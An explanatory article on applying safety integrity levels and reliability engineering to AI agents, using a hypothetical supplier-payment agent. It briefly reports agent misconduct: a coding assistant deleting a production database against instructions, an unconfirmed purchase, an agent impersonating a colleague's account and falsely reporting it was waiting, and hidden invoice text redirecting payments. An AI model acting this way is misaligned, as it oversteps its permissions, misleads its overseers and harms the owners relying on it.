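# Dependability targets and integrity levels for AI agents whose success varies from task to task

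## Integrity levels, failure rates and AI agents

An AI agent is a language model with the tools and software that let it take actions, such as editing code, issuing refunds or changing database records. Developers usually summarise an agent's performance as a success rate, the share of test tasks that it completes correctly. Engineers who build railway signalling or emergency shutdown systems for chemical plants instead start by working out how much harm a failure could do. From that they derive how often the system may fail dangerously, and they set the demands on its design and testing to match. The resulting grade is called an integrity level.

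Anyone who wants to apply the method to agents must decide what an owner can trust an agent to do if it completes, for example, 95% of its tasks.

Whether a 95% success rate is good enough depends mostly on what happens in the other 5% of cases. If the agent drafts letters that a clerk reads before posting, one bad draft in twenty takes the clerk a few minutes to fix. But an agent that can write to a company's live database can destroy the company's data in a single failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists cases of this sort. A coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database against explicit instructions, and OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works through a web browser, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Both agents had appeared capable in internal assessments.

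### Reliability, safety and dangerous failure

Dependability is the ability to deliver service that users can justifiably trust. It includes reliability and safety, which people often conflate in everyday speech. A system is reliable if it does its job without failing, over a stated period and under stated conditions. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) takes this definition from the dependability standards. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk (IEC, 2022). This definition comes from an overview by the International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics and software.

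An agent can be reliable or safe without being both. An agent that keeps making small, harmless errors is unreliable but quite safe, and so is one that refuses every task. An agent that completes 99.9% of bank transfers and sends the rest to strangers is reliable by most people's standards but still unsafe.

A demand is one occasion on which the agent, or a check on it, has to perform. For a spam filter, a demand is one message. Zhao suggests that in customer support, a demand may be the whole job of resolving a billing dispute over several turns of conversation.

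IEC (2003), in the sister standard for the process industries, calls a failure dangerous if it could leave the safety system in a hazardous state or unable to do its job. For agents, a slightly wider definition is more useful: a dangerous failure is one that can lead to the harm under analysis, even though another safeguard may catch it. A safe failure cannot lead to that harm. Plant engineers call it a nuisance trip when a plant shuts down unnecessarily, which disrupts production but hurts nobody. An agent's unnecessary stop to ask a human is a safe failure of the same kind.

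This distinction matters a lot for agents because their failures vary so much in severity, and a success rate counts them all equally. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most of these failures are benign and some are catastrophic.

### Random and systematic failures

The definitions part of IEC 61508 (IEC, 1997) describes a random hardware failure as one that happens at a random time and results from some form of degradation. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will stick, but among ten thousand relays of the same type, the number that stick each year is fairly steady. Engineers can measure that rate and use it in calculations.

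A systematic failure has a definite cause in the design, specification, manufacturing process or operating procedures, and it will recur until someone changes that cause. Replacing a part with an identical one does not fix it. The ILO Encyclopaedia, the International Labour Organization's reference work on safety at work, gives the example of a failure triggered by a particular combination of inputs.

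Integrity levels exist because of systematic failures. According to IEC, designers in the 1970s concentrated on random hardware failures, but had to pay much more attention to systematic ones as systems grew more complex. IEC cites a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents involving control systems. The primary cause was in the specification in 44% of them, in design and implementation in 15%, and in installation and commissioning in 6%, so roughly two thirds of the incidents were primarily caused by faults introduced before the system entered service.

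Software has only systematic failures. If a frozen, deterministic program fails on a certain input in a certain state, it will fail on it every time. It may seem odd, then, to speak of its *probability* of failure. Zhao gives two reasons for doing so: the assessor does not know which inputs trigger the faults, and nobody knows which inputs will arrive. For a program that answers separate demands, the two combine into a sum:

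PFD = Σ P(x) · F(x), taken over all possible demands x

PFD is the probability of failure on demand. P(x) is the probability that the next demand is x (engineers call the full set of these probabilities the operational profile), and F(x) is 1 if the program fails dangerously on x and 0 if it does not. Suppose a program mishandles only dates before 1970, it mishandles all of them, and each such error is dangerous. The same code then has a PFD of 0.2 in an archive where one record in five carries an early date, and 10⁻⁶ in a shop where one order in a million does.

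For the same reason, a count of faults is a poor guide to reliability. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing a hundred of those faults would lower the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one that causes a failure every five years would lower it by 0.2.

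A trained model does not wear out, so in IEC's scheme an agent's failures are systematic. But most agents generate their output partly by chance, so an agent that fails a task once may succeed at it the next time. F(x) is then a probability between 0 and 1 instead of exactly 0 or 1, and it varies from task to task, perhaps from close to 0 to close to 1. Although such failures are random in the ordinary sense, they are still systematic in IEC's scheme, because nothing has degraded and the remedy is still a change to the design.

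### The bands of IEC 61508

A safety integrity level, or SIL, is one of four grades that engineers assign to a safety function, with SIL 4 the highest. A safety function is a protective action against a specific hazardous event. In an IEC example, valve Y should open within two seconds when the pressure in vessel X rises to 2.6 bar, to prevent the vessel from rupturing, and the function has to meet SIL 2. The level applies to the whole function, which here includes the sensor, the logic and the valve. Calling a language model "SIL 2" is therefore meaningless unless someone specifies what function the model performs and what harm it guards against.

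Each level combines a band of tolerable failure rates with requirements on how developers specify, design and test the system. Part 1 of the standard (IEC, 1997) gives the bands in two units.

| Safety integrity level | Rare demands: average probability of failure on demand | Frequent or continuous demands: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | at least 10⁻⁵, below 10⁻⁴ | at least 10⁻⁹, below 10⁻⁸ |
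| SIL 3 | at least 10⁻⁴, below 10⁻³ | at least 10⁻⁸, below 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | at least 10⁻³, below 10⁻² | at least 10⁻⁷, below 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | at least 10⁻², below 10⁻¹ | at least 10⁻⁶, below 10⁻⁵ |

"Rare" means at most one demand a year and at most twice as many demands as routine tests for hidden faults. An emergency shutdown system is the typical case. All other functions fall in the hourly column, including those that control a process continuously. The draft third edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) lists high demand and continuous demand as separate modes and adds new definitions for artificial intelligence.

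The two units suit functions that are needed rarely and functions that are needed often. A stuck shutdown valve does no harm until the pressure rises, so the accident rate is the demand rate multiplied by the PFD. When demands arrive many times a day, one follows a dangerous fault almost immediately, so the accident rate is roughly the failure rate. The two columns agree at one demand a year. A year has 8,760 hours, or about 10⁴, so a function with a PFD of 10⁻² and one demand a year allows about 10⁻² accidents a year, or 10⁻⁶ an hour. The same factor of 10⁴ separates the columns in every row.

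Writers on AI often quote one edge of a SIL band as if it were the whole requirement. Rabanser and colleagues give SIL 4 as a dangerous failure probability below 10⁻⁵, but that is the lower edge of the band, and a function qualifies if its probability is below 10⁻⁴. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), from the train manufacturer Alstom, equates SIL 4 with one failure in 100,000 years. That corresponds to about 10⁻⁹ failures an hour, but a function with a rate just under 10⁻⁸ an hour would still be SIL 4 and would fail about once in 11,000 years.

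IEC does not let any single system claim better than the lower limits of SIL 4, which are 10⁻⁵ failures per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour, because it judged that relatively complex electronics could not achieve more at the time. The process standard also limits claims for an ordinary control system that does not conform to it. Engineers must assume at least 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour when that system's failures put demands on the safeguards. If they count the same system as a safeguard, they may credit it with cutting risk only by a factor of less than ten. The limits for an agent straight from its developer would presumably be at least as strict.

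A low failure rate is not enough to meet a SIL. Engineers can calculate whether a hardware design meets the failure-rate band for its SIL, but IEC accepts that they have to rely on qualitative judgement for systematic failures. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) explains that software developers therefore meet a SIL by applying techniques that are more rigorous at higher levels. People have long disputed whether a measured failure rate could ever replace those techniques.

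### Levels in aviation and cars

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) compares several other industries' scales and gives approximate hourly failure rates for their levels. Aviation software has levels A to E, for failures whose effects range from catastrophic to none. Level A corresponds to about 10⁻⁹ failures an hour, B to 10⁻⁷, C to 10⁻⁵ and D to 10⁻³. Automotive levels run in the opposite direction, from A at about 10⁻⁶ to D, the strictest, at about 10⁻⁸. The automotive level depends on how severe the injuries would be, how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters, and how easily the driver could keep control. Only the worst combination is rated D. For example, an airbag that inflates unprompted is rated D, while the failure of both rear lights is rated A. Because a driver's ability to intervene lowers the level, Lohn expected more automation to raise the level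 of some functions. Lohn acknowledged that reducing any of these levels to a failure rate does the standards a disservice, and used the rates only as a rough guide to the size of the problem.

### Image classifiers against the bands in 2020

Lohn's test case was ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs on which AI had achieved some of its most celebrated results. In September 2020 the best classifiers put the right label first on between 85% and 90% of images, and had it among their top five guesses on more than 95%. Lohn put the failure rates at worse than 10⁻² per use, which corresponds to SIL 1, the lowest level in the rare-demand column. This was slightly generous, because a classifier that is right 88% of the time has a failure rate of 0.12, which is too high for SIL 1. Only the five-guess score falls within that band.

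The gap was far wider when measured per hour. A classifier that processes ten images a second processes 36,000 an hour. To limit its errors to one in a thousand hours, the least strict numerical target in aviation, it would need an accuracy of 0.99999997. The lowest automotive level is a thousand times stricter than that. Lohn concluded that AI had a reliability problem and that it was premature to talk of a testing problem.

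Those scores are now out of date, and the comparison was rough even then, because it treated every wrong label as a failure of the kind the bands limit, though many wrong labels would hurt nobody. A system can also be more reliable than its parts. Lohn points out that car engineers may build a level D function from two level B components if the two are properly independent. Still, the railway industry was drawing much the same conclusion six years later. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues write that AI models typically aim for an accuracy of 80–99%, which falls short of the hourly rates for any SIL, and that railways use AI only where safety does not depend on it.

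### The agent with a 95% success rate

The SIL table's column for rare demands applies only to functions that have to act once a year or less. It therefore can't be used for an agent with 100 tasks a day, even if the agent completes 95% of them and its failure rate of 0.05 per task lies inside the column's SIL 1 band. Such an agent handles about four tasks an hour and fails roughly once every five hours. If harm can follow directly from a failure, the agent may fail dangerously on no more than one task in about 420,000 to stay below 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, the upper edge of SIL 1. This means that at most one in about 21,000 of its failures may be dangerous.

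For an agent that summarises meetings, that may well be true. For one that pays invoices, the owner would need strong evidence about what happens in the 5% of tasks it fails, and measuring the 95% success rate more precisely would not provide it. The target is easier to meet if the agent serves as a check that rarely has to act. A failure rate of 0.05 might then be good enough, as long as the test tasks resembled the emergencies in which the check would have to work.

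A single success rate is not enough because, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks can have the same rate as one that fails at random, and a formatting error lowers the rate as much as a deleted file. The owner also cannot add a second agent as a checker and multiply the two failure rates unless the failures are independent, meaning that the first agent's failure on a task does not change the second's chance of failing on it. If each agent fails on one task in twenty, the pair fails on one in 400 if the failures are independent, but still on one in twenty if both fail on the same tasks.

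## Choosing between a failure rate and a level of rigour

A limit of one dangerous failure in about 420,000 tasks is useful only if an agent has a failure probability that someone can determine. Lohn quotes two well-known safety standards that cast doubt on this for any software. According to MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for system safety, it is "difficult at best" to determine how likely a single software function is to fail, and the estimate cannot be based on historical data. DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software, warns that the likelihood of a software error "cannot be quantified in the same way as for random hardware failures".

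Both sentences are compatible with software having a failure probability. The military standard's objection is about whether anyone can determine that probability, and from what data. The aviation warning is about the chance that the code contains an error, not the chance that it fails. Many of the errors Adams studied in IBM products almost never caused a failure.

### Rigour in place of a rate

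IEC 61508 ties software levels to development techniques, so nobody has to measure how often the finished program fails. Tables in its software part list the techniques and show how strongly the standard recommends each one at each SIL. A team that needs SIL 3 chooses techniques from the SIL 3 column, and an assessor checks that the team applied them properly. According to IEC, the forthcoming third edition of Part 1 distinguishes more clearly between the SIL that a function requires and the "systematic capability" that its developers have achieved.

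The reasoning is that each phase of development finds and removes faults from the phases before it. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written by the consultancy Adelard for Britain's nuclear regulator, explains that developers in the nuclear industry have to demonstrate "production excellence" from the first specification to the commissioned system. Independent assessors then examine the result and, if they are satisfied, treat the software's remaining systematic failures as negligible. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) describes this as the normal practice, which leaves the whole budget of random failures for the hardware.

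Khlaaf adds that a failure rate is a poor tool for finding design mistakes. If two parts of a program sometimes overwrite each other's data, engineers can't work out the cause of the resulting failures just by counting them.

### The case for a failure rate

Software reliability theory takes the user's point of view. Even a program that never changes fails at irregular intervals, because the demands on it vary, and its user can estimate how often it fails. The program can therefore have a probability of failure even if every failure has a definite cause. This probability is a different quantity from the one in the aviation warning.

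IEC 61508 itself has a statistical route, called "proven in use", and IEC has revised the annex on it for the third edition. Braband and Schäbe give the requirement for SIL 4 as 3 × 10⁸ hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years of operation, and say that this much operation is hard to accumulate in practice.

Rigour and testing can also support each other. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) use a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which treats confidence in the development process as a probability. If a system runs for n hours without failing, an assessor with no other information can give only about even odds that it will run for another n hours without failing. But an assessor who was already 95% confident that the system had no dangerous faults can conclude from the same test that another 10n hours without failure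 are likely. For conventional software, then, the dispute is largely about how much of each kind of evidence to collect.

Bloomfield and Rushby warn that AI components may not qualify for this bonus, because traditional assurance does not work on them and so gives the assessor no good grounds for the 95%.

### What changes with an agent

Agents are easier to measure than most safety equipment. An engineer can estimate F(x) for a refund request directly by resetting a test environment and running the same request a thousand times overnight. Adelard accepts that AI failures are systematic in principle, but considers it more practical to treat them as random because engineers cannot predict which inputs will cause them.

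Training adds another source of chance. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from a group of French aerospace, rail and car companies and researchers, notes that the automotive standard ISO 26262 deals with random and systematic failures in hardware but only systematic ones in software. It argues that a trained model has both, because its behaviour depends partly on which examples happened to be in the training data. It concludes that software standards in their current form do not apply to machine learning. If the standards did cover random errors, the model's specification would have to include an acceptable error rate.

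This kind of chance differs from the variation between an agent's runs. Its result is fixed once training ends and is the same for everyone who uses that version of the model, so running a task again does not average it out.

Rigour is much harder to apply to an AI model. Khlaaf explains that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, so inspecting the design reveals little about the model's behaviour. Engineers also cannot correct one error in isolation because, according to Adelard, a change to the training data or the model alters its behaviour on all inputs, including those it used to handle correctly. Good practice in AI development is also so unsettled that any list of approved techniques may soon be out of date. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the British engineering institution IET, describes a gap between the way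 developers build AI and the methods that conventional standards recommend, and proposes to fill it with alternative safety arguments.

The gap affects only part of the agent. The prescribed techniques work as well on the code that checks permissions, calls the payment system and keeps the logs as they do on any other ordinary software, because that is what this code is.

Sampling also has a serious weakness, because it covers only the tasks that somebody thought to test. Adelard argues that a model's output can vary so erratically with its input that success on two similar cases doesn't guarantee success on a case between them. It also doubts that any amount of testing could give engineers as much confidence in an AI component as they expect to have in conventional software. That position is reasonable for a nuclear plant, but it matters less for an agent that sorts support tickets and needs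 to be right 98% of the time.

On balance, an agent has a failure probability, provided the assessor specifies the version and the mix of tasks. Evidence for this probability will have to be mostly statistical, because the development process provides little other evidence.

### What the level should apply to

Braband and Schäbe, who work for Siemens Mobility and the inspection company TÜV Rheinland, see no reason to exempt AI from integrity levels. The hazard analysis treats a control system as a black box, so the required SIL depends on what happens when the box goes wrong, whatever is inside. A robot that gives patients medicine would surely need a SIL. An assistance system normally would not, if a human can always override it. (Adelard's condition for relying on a human supervisor is stricter: the person must be able to recognise when to step in and still have time to reach a safe state.)

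Where Braband and Schäbe depart from normal practice is in giving the AI part of the budget for random failures. Their example is a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement. Suppose it is dangerous to call a left object "right", and the function must meet SIL 1, which allows a probability of failure on demand of up to 0.1. They give 0.05 to the hardware and 0.05 to the algorithm, and divide the algorithm's share as follows:

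α + 2γ = 0.05

Here α is the chance of misclassifying a left object. The classifier has to estimate the mean and spread of the left objects from its training sample, and γ is the chance that the true value of either lies outside its confidence limit. Braband and Schäbe choose α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125.

If the measurement follows a normal distribution, α = 0.025 puts the cut-off about two standard deviations above the mean for left objects. The same split at SIL 4, with a total budget of 10⁻⁴, would put it about four standard deviations above the mean. Hardly any training examples lie there, so the result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the distribution is normal. Braband and Schäbe say that a real project would have to justify that assumption. They also want the developer to disclose the model to the assessor, and expect the analysis to get harder as models become more flexible.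 A language model is about as flexible as models get, so an assessor could not analyse an agent this way and would have to rely on testing instead.

Khlaaf objects at an earlier stage, because nobody can analyse the hazards of a model that has no defined use. The possible applications, and so the possible harms, are too numerous. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and no equivalent certificate exists for vehicles in general. Khlaaf therefore asks for a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general model. This is compatible with Braband and Schäbe's view, since their black box always controls some particular piece of equipment. A required level can be set for an agent that pays invoices for one company, but not for the language model inside it.

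Bloomfield and Rushby would trust the AI as little as possible. They think engineers need a nearly complete understanding of any component on which safety depends, which is not feasible with AI. They would surround the AI with simpler "guards" that block dangerous actions, and assure the guards by conventional means. Braband and Schäbe similarly see only two ways to use AI without an extensive safety assessment. Engineers can choose an application where failure has no critical consequences, or add a simple conventional system, with the necessary SIL, that checks every dangerous decision.

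However, some guards need AI themselves. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a self-driving car, whose guard has to perceive other vehicles. For an office agent, a rule that blocks payments above €5,000 is simple to write and test, but a guard that detects forged invoices has to read them and may need a second model to do so. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest guarding the guard with something simpler, and repeating this until the last layer is conventional.

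### Certifying the agent as an operator

An agent that handles refunds does a job that a person used to do, so an assessor might examine it the way authorities examine people. Lohn lists the usual elements as tests, hours of experience and continued monitoring of fitness for duty. Pilots and nuclear operators need a minimum number of supervised hours, and a driver can lose a licence for driving badly.

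Engineers also have a long tradition of assigning probabilities to human error, known as human reliability analysis. One widely used method is HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, which J. C. Williams developed in Britain in the 1980s. The analyst first matches the job to one of several generic task types, each with a nominal error probability. Four of them, in shortened form, are:

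| Type of task | Nominal error probability |
|---|---|
| Totally unfamiliar, done at speed, with no real idea of the consequences | 0.55 |
| Complex, needing a high level of understanding and skill | 0.16 |
| Routine, well practised and rapid, needing little skill | 0.02 |
| Completely familiar, well designed and highly practised, with time to correct mistakes | 0.0004 |

The analyst then adjusts the figure for conditions that make errors more likely:

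P = P₀ × Π [(mᵢ − 1) · aᵢ + 1]

P₀ is the nominal probability, mᵢ is the largest factor by which condition i can multiply it, and aᵢ, between 0 and 1, is the analyst's judgement of how strongly the condition applies. For a shortage of time, m is 11. If a clerk on a routine task is moderately rushed (a = 0.5), the multiplier is 6 and the error probability rises from 0.02 to 0.12.

HEART suits agents in one respect, because it gives a different error rate for each type of task. But its rates describe people, and tasks that are hard for people may be easy for agents, or the reverse, so an assessor would need new task types and new measurements. Adelard also notes that human reliability analysis depends on accurate descriptions of the system and clear criteria for success, and AI often lacks both.

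Examinations designed for people also work poorly for AI agents. An examiner who passes a learner driver after forty minutes assumes the learner has many abilities that the test never covered, such as recognising a child. Adelard warns that people readily assume a fluent language model has the understanding they would expect of a human operator, even when it has none.

Lohn's main objection is that human operators differ from one another, while a fault in an AI system can affect the entire fleet. Suppose invoices come in 50 equally common layouts and each of a thousand clerks misreads one layout, which varies from clerk to clerk. About 20 clerks then misread any given layout. A thousand copies of a model that misreads one layout have the same 2% error rate, but all thousand misread that layout.

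Lohn also points out an advantage of this uniformity. Thorough tests of one copy of a model apply to every copy, whereas testing every human operator in depth is impractical. For both reasons, Lohn considered software certification the better fit in 2020 and thought that licensing AI as an operator was promising but not a near-term solution.

### Where the standards stand

As of early December 2026, the 2010 second edition of IEC 61508 is still current. The final vote on Part 1 of the third edition closed on November 13, according to IEC, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The 2010 edition barely covers AI. Braband and Schäbe found one entry in its software tables, which marks AI for fault correction as "not recommended" from SIL 2 to SIL 4. They read this as a warning against systems that reconfigure themselves after a fault,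 not as a ban on AI that performs the function itself.

The third edition relies on a classification from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report of 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces that report unchanged. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I: developers can build and review it under existing safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but additional methods can make up the difference.
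- Class III: no known set of methods reduces the risk sufficiently.

Deep learning models are likely to be in Class II or III. A separate scale, from A to D, describes how the AI is used. At level A it is part of the safety-related system, at B it only helps to develop that system, and at C it can affect a safety function indirectly. At level D, engineers have isolated the AI, for example in a sandbox, so it has no effect on a safety function. For Class III technology, the report gives an approach only for level D.

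This is a problem for engineers who want to put a guard around a Class III agent. The report's example of level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. An agent that keeps attempting forbidden payments fits this example, because each attempt requires its guard to act. To reach level D, the engineers would have to show that the guard works no matter how often the agent triggers it.

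IEC's draft scope for the third edition covers Class I algorithms. It covers Class II algorithms only if developers also meet the requirements of a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For Class III algorithms, it applies SILs only to the hardware that runs them. The scope excludes a system that can make the risk tolerable on its own with less than SIL 1 performance, so some low-risk agents would fall outside the standard.

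TS 22440 is unfinished. DIN, the German standards institute, describes the first part in *Artificial intelligence* as covering requirements for AI inside safety functions, conventional safeguards around AI, and AI that helps to develop safety functions. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* lists the third part, which will contain worked examples, as a committee draft whose comment period closed in April 2026. The classes and usage levels in TR 5469 do not correspond to bands of failure rates, so an assessor cannot use them to determine an agent's SIL.

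### What each choice requires of the assessor

An assessor who chooses a failure rate for the invoice agent has to fix the model version, define what counts as a dangerous failure and show that the test tasks resemble the company's real invoices. The result is no longer valid if the model version, the definition or the invoices change. If the developer replaces the model, the old figure becomes the kind of historical data that MIL-STD-882E rules out.

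Choosing a level of rigour means naming the techniques and explaining how they remove faults. The assessor can use the existing tables to do this for the payment code and the permission checks, but there is no such list for the model. A certificate that covered only the surrounding code would leave out the model, which is the part most likely to misread an invoice.

With a guard in place, the assessor has to prove less about the agent and more about the guard. How much more depends on what the assessor assumes about the agent. At 100 tasks a day, an assessor who assumes that the agent attempts a dangerous payment on every task must show that the guard would miss no more than one in about 420,000. If tests show that the agent attempts a dangerous payment on at most one task in 1,000, the guard may miss one attempt in 420. That is far easier to achieve, but the safety case then depends on a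 measured failure rate for the agent.

An owner who treats the agent as an operator commits to supervising it for a number of hours, licensing it for each type of task and being ready to withdraw a licence. Since all copies of the agent share the same faults, a serious error by one would be grounds for suspending all of them from that type of task.

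## Defining the task, the failure and the pattern of use

An assessor has to decide what a failure rate measures before assigning one to an agent. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with evidence, a definition of failure and a description of the operating conditions. The definition and the conditions come first because they determine which evidence is relevant.

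A hypothetical company uses an agent to handle 10,000 supplier payments a year. Most are for routine invoices, some involve a change to the supplier's bank details, and a few are for disputed invoices. The agent can read the company's orders and contracts, edit supplier records and send money.

### What counts as one demand

A demand could be a single reply, a whole conversation or a completed job, and the same agent has a different failure rate for each. Suppose that 0.5% of an agent's replies contain a serious mistake, that a job takes ten replies, and that one serious mistake ruins the job. If the mistakes are independent, the agent fails on 4.9% of its jobs.

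Software engineers usually choose a unit for measuring reliability that suits the product. Williams (2014), in *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, defines reliability over either a period of time or a number of "natural units", which for a telephone exchange might be calls. For AI systems, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* suggests miles, task-hours or tool calls. Tool calls are a poor unit for the payment agent. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, note that repeated failures can lengthen a task from twenty operations to eighty. If the agent gets the payment wrong either way, its failure rate per call is four times lower over eighty calls than over twenty, although the company is no better off. The company cares about payments, so one demand is one payment, including everything the agent does to prepare it.

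Tasks also have to be independent. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines reliability as the probability that a model handles a given number of future tasks without failure. It assumes that one task does not affect the next, which is reasonable if each starts in a new session with no memory of earlier ones. It excludes agents that carry memory or the effects of tool use from task to task.

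The payment agent could easily violate this assumption. If it saves a wrong account number for a supplier, every later payment to that supplier may go to the wrong account. Starting each payment in a new session does not help, because the mistake is in the supplier database. An assessor who finds twelve misdirected payments caused by this error has evidence of only one independent mistake.

### Where a task begins and ends

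In Zhao's customer-support example, a task begins when a customer raises a new billing dispute. It ends when the customer gets an adequate answer, is handed over to a person, or gives up, or when the conversation reaches a preset length limit.

The limit is necessary because some agents never finish. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy it and start a server. The agent, which was logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes. If nothing had ended it, the task would have stayed open and never counted as a failure.

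The choice of starting point also affects which runs count as failures. Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. In ten of them, the managing agent had given its team a garbled or substituted version of the task. An assessor who treated the task as starting when the team received its instructions might conclude that the team had done good work. For the invented company, a task therefore starts when the supplier's invoice or request arrives.

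Some runs end for reasons unrelated to the model's decisions. In the logs of 58 failed runs of one system, Magentic-One, Wang and colleagues found that the model provider's content filter had crashed the coordinating agent in 26. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. These runs belong in the failure rate because the user gets a wrong answer whichever component caused it. Wang and colleagues recommend counting every attempted task and reporting such crashes separately from the agents' own errors, which also helps engineers see what to fix.

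### Which outcomes are dangerous

Wang and colleagues separate three properties that a single run can violate:

- Reliability: the agent completes the task.
- Safety: the agent completes the task within the rules, or stops in a way the rules allow.
- Integrity: conditions that should hold throughout the task do hold, and text that the agent reads cannot give it orders.

An agent that pays a genuine invoice but overwrites another supplier's record while doing so has completed its task and violated integrity. The same is true of an agent that obeys hidden text in an invoice telling it to use a different account.

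This definition bases safety on rules, whereas the dependability standards base it on risk. An agent that saves an invoice in a forbidden folder breaks a rule but probably hurts nobody, so the company still has to sort violations by their consequences. Zhao does this with severity grades. In the customer-support example, the serious grades include materially incorrect advice, disclosure of private account information and a false report that a dispute is resolved, but not an awkward phrase.

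The invented company calls a payment harmful if the agent sends money to the wrong account or sends money that the company does not owe. It counts the payment even if a colleague or the bank then stops it, because the figure has to measure the agent without its safeguards. Paying late or choosing the wrong accounting code is a harmless failure. Paying the same invoice twice is harmful, and the danger is realistic. In UndoBench, a benchmark cited by Wang and colleagues, agents that simply retried after losing a confirmation message duplicated the action in 53% of trials.

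Checking only where the money went would miss some dangerous behaviour, because an agent that changes a supplier's bank details without verifying the request does no harm if the request is genuine. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) deal with this by recording several measurements of each run, then applying a fixed rule that turns them into success or failure. One of their tasks is to decide from hospital records whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. They evaluate the agent's verdict, whether it found the necessary evidence and whether it applied the right clinical rule. If the payment company also keeps its measurements separate from its rule for success, it can later decide to count unverified changes as dangerous without repeating its tests.

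### Scoring stops and hand-overs

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* describes an agent as behaving reliably when it notices a gap in its reasoning and asks a person for help. That makes sense for a safety target, but if every hand-over counted as a success, an agent that handed over all 10,000 payments would have a perfect score and be useless. It is better to report hand-overs separately from correct payments, harmless failures and harmful payments.

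A stop should also count as safe only if it leaves the records in an acceptable state. If the agent replaces a supplier's bank details and then stops to ask whether the request was genuine, the next payment may go to the new account.

Hand-overs also affect the denominator of the failure rate. If the agent receives 10,000 payments, hands over 2,000 and makes 20 harmful ones among the remaining 8,000, the rate is 0.0020 per payment received and 0.0025 per payment it carried out itself. The company needs the first rate to predict its yearly losses and the second to judge how far it can trust a payment that nobody reviewed.

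Chatrath and colleagues measured how much human work a target can require. They ran 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits and looked for the rule that sent the fewest audits to a clinician while bringing the agent and its reviewers to 76% accuracy together, then tested that rule on new cases. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of audits and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To meet the target, GPT-5.4 needed a clinician to review 39.2% of its audits and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 audits. Two agents with almost the same accuracy can need different amounts of supervision because one's mistakes are easier to pick out in advance.

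### The operational profile

In an operational profile that Musa (1999) gives for a call-forwarding service, 18% of the operations are voice calls that someone answers and that involve no pager. Nobody can list every possible invoice with its probability like this, so the assessor groups tasks into classes. The overall failure probability is then a weighted sum:

p = Σ wᵢ · pᵢ, taken over all task classes i

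Here wᵢ is the share of tasks that belong to class i, and pᵢ is the probability of a dangerous failure on a task from that class. For the invented company, the figures are:

| Task class | Share of tasks | Chance of a harmful payment | Harmful payments a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine invoices | 90% | 0.0005 | 4.5 |
| Changes of bank details | 9% | 0.01 | 9 |
| Disputed invoices | 1% | 0.2 | 20 |
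| All tasks | 100% | 0.00335 | 33.5 |

Disputed invoices are 1% of the work and account for 60% of the harmful payments. If people handled all 100 disputed invoices and made no harmful payments themselves, the yearly total of harmful payments would fall from 33.5 to 13.5.

Suppose a delivery problem raises the share of disputed invoices to 5% and lowers the share of routine ones to 86%. The average chance of a harmful payment rises to 0.0113, and the company should expect about 113 harmful payments a year instead of 33.5. The agent and its failure probability on each class of task have not changed.

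If the payments are independent draws from the profile, the chance of completing 100 of them without a harmful one is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is 71% with the original mix and 32% with the new one.

The company may not know its future mix this precisely. Zhao suggests using a range of plausible profiles in that case. If the company cannot rule out 5% disputed invoices, it should plan for a failure probability of 0.0113.

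Fraud is harder to handle because, as Zhao notes, attackers adapt to a system's defences and need not follow any profile based on normal use. Once fraudsters discover that the agent accepts forged requests to change bank details, they will send more. The 9% share and the 0.01 failure probability could then both rise, so the company needs a separate security analysis for such requests.

### Forming the task classes

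For conventional software, Briand (2010) treats two operations as distinct if the software processes them so differently that they are likely to contain different faults. Similarly, two agent tasks can be treated as distinct if they are likely to go wrong for different reasons. For example, matching an invoice to an order mostly takes careful reading, while settling a dispute means weighing two conflicting accounts.

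Task classes should also reflect the consequences of failure. Even if the agent were equally likely to fail on a €50 invoice and a €500,000 one, the company would want them in different classes, because it could tolerate far fewer failures on the larger one. The company should also be able to tell which class a task belongs to before the agent starts work. Otherwise it cannot count how often each class occurs or send a class of tasks to a person.

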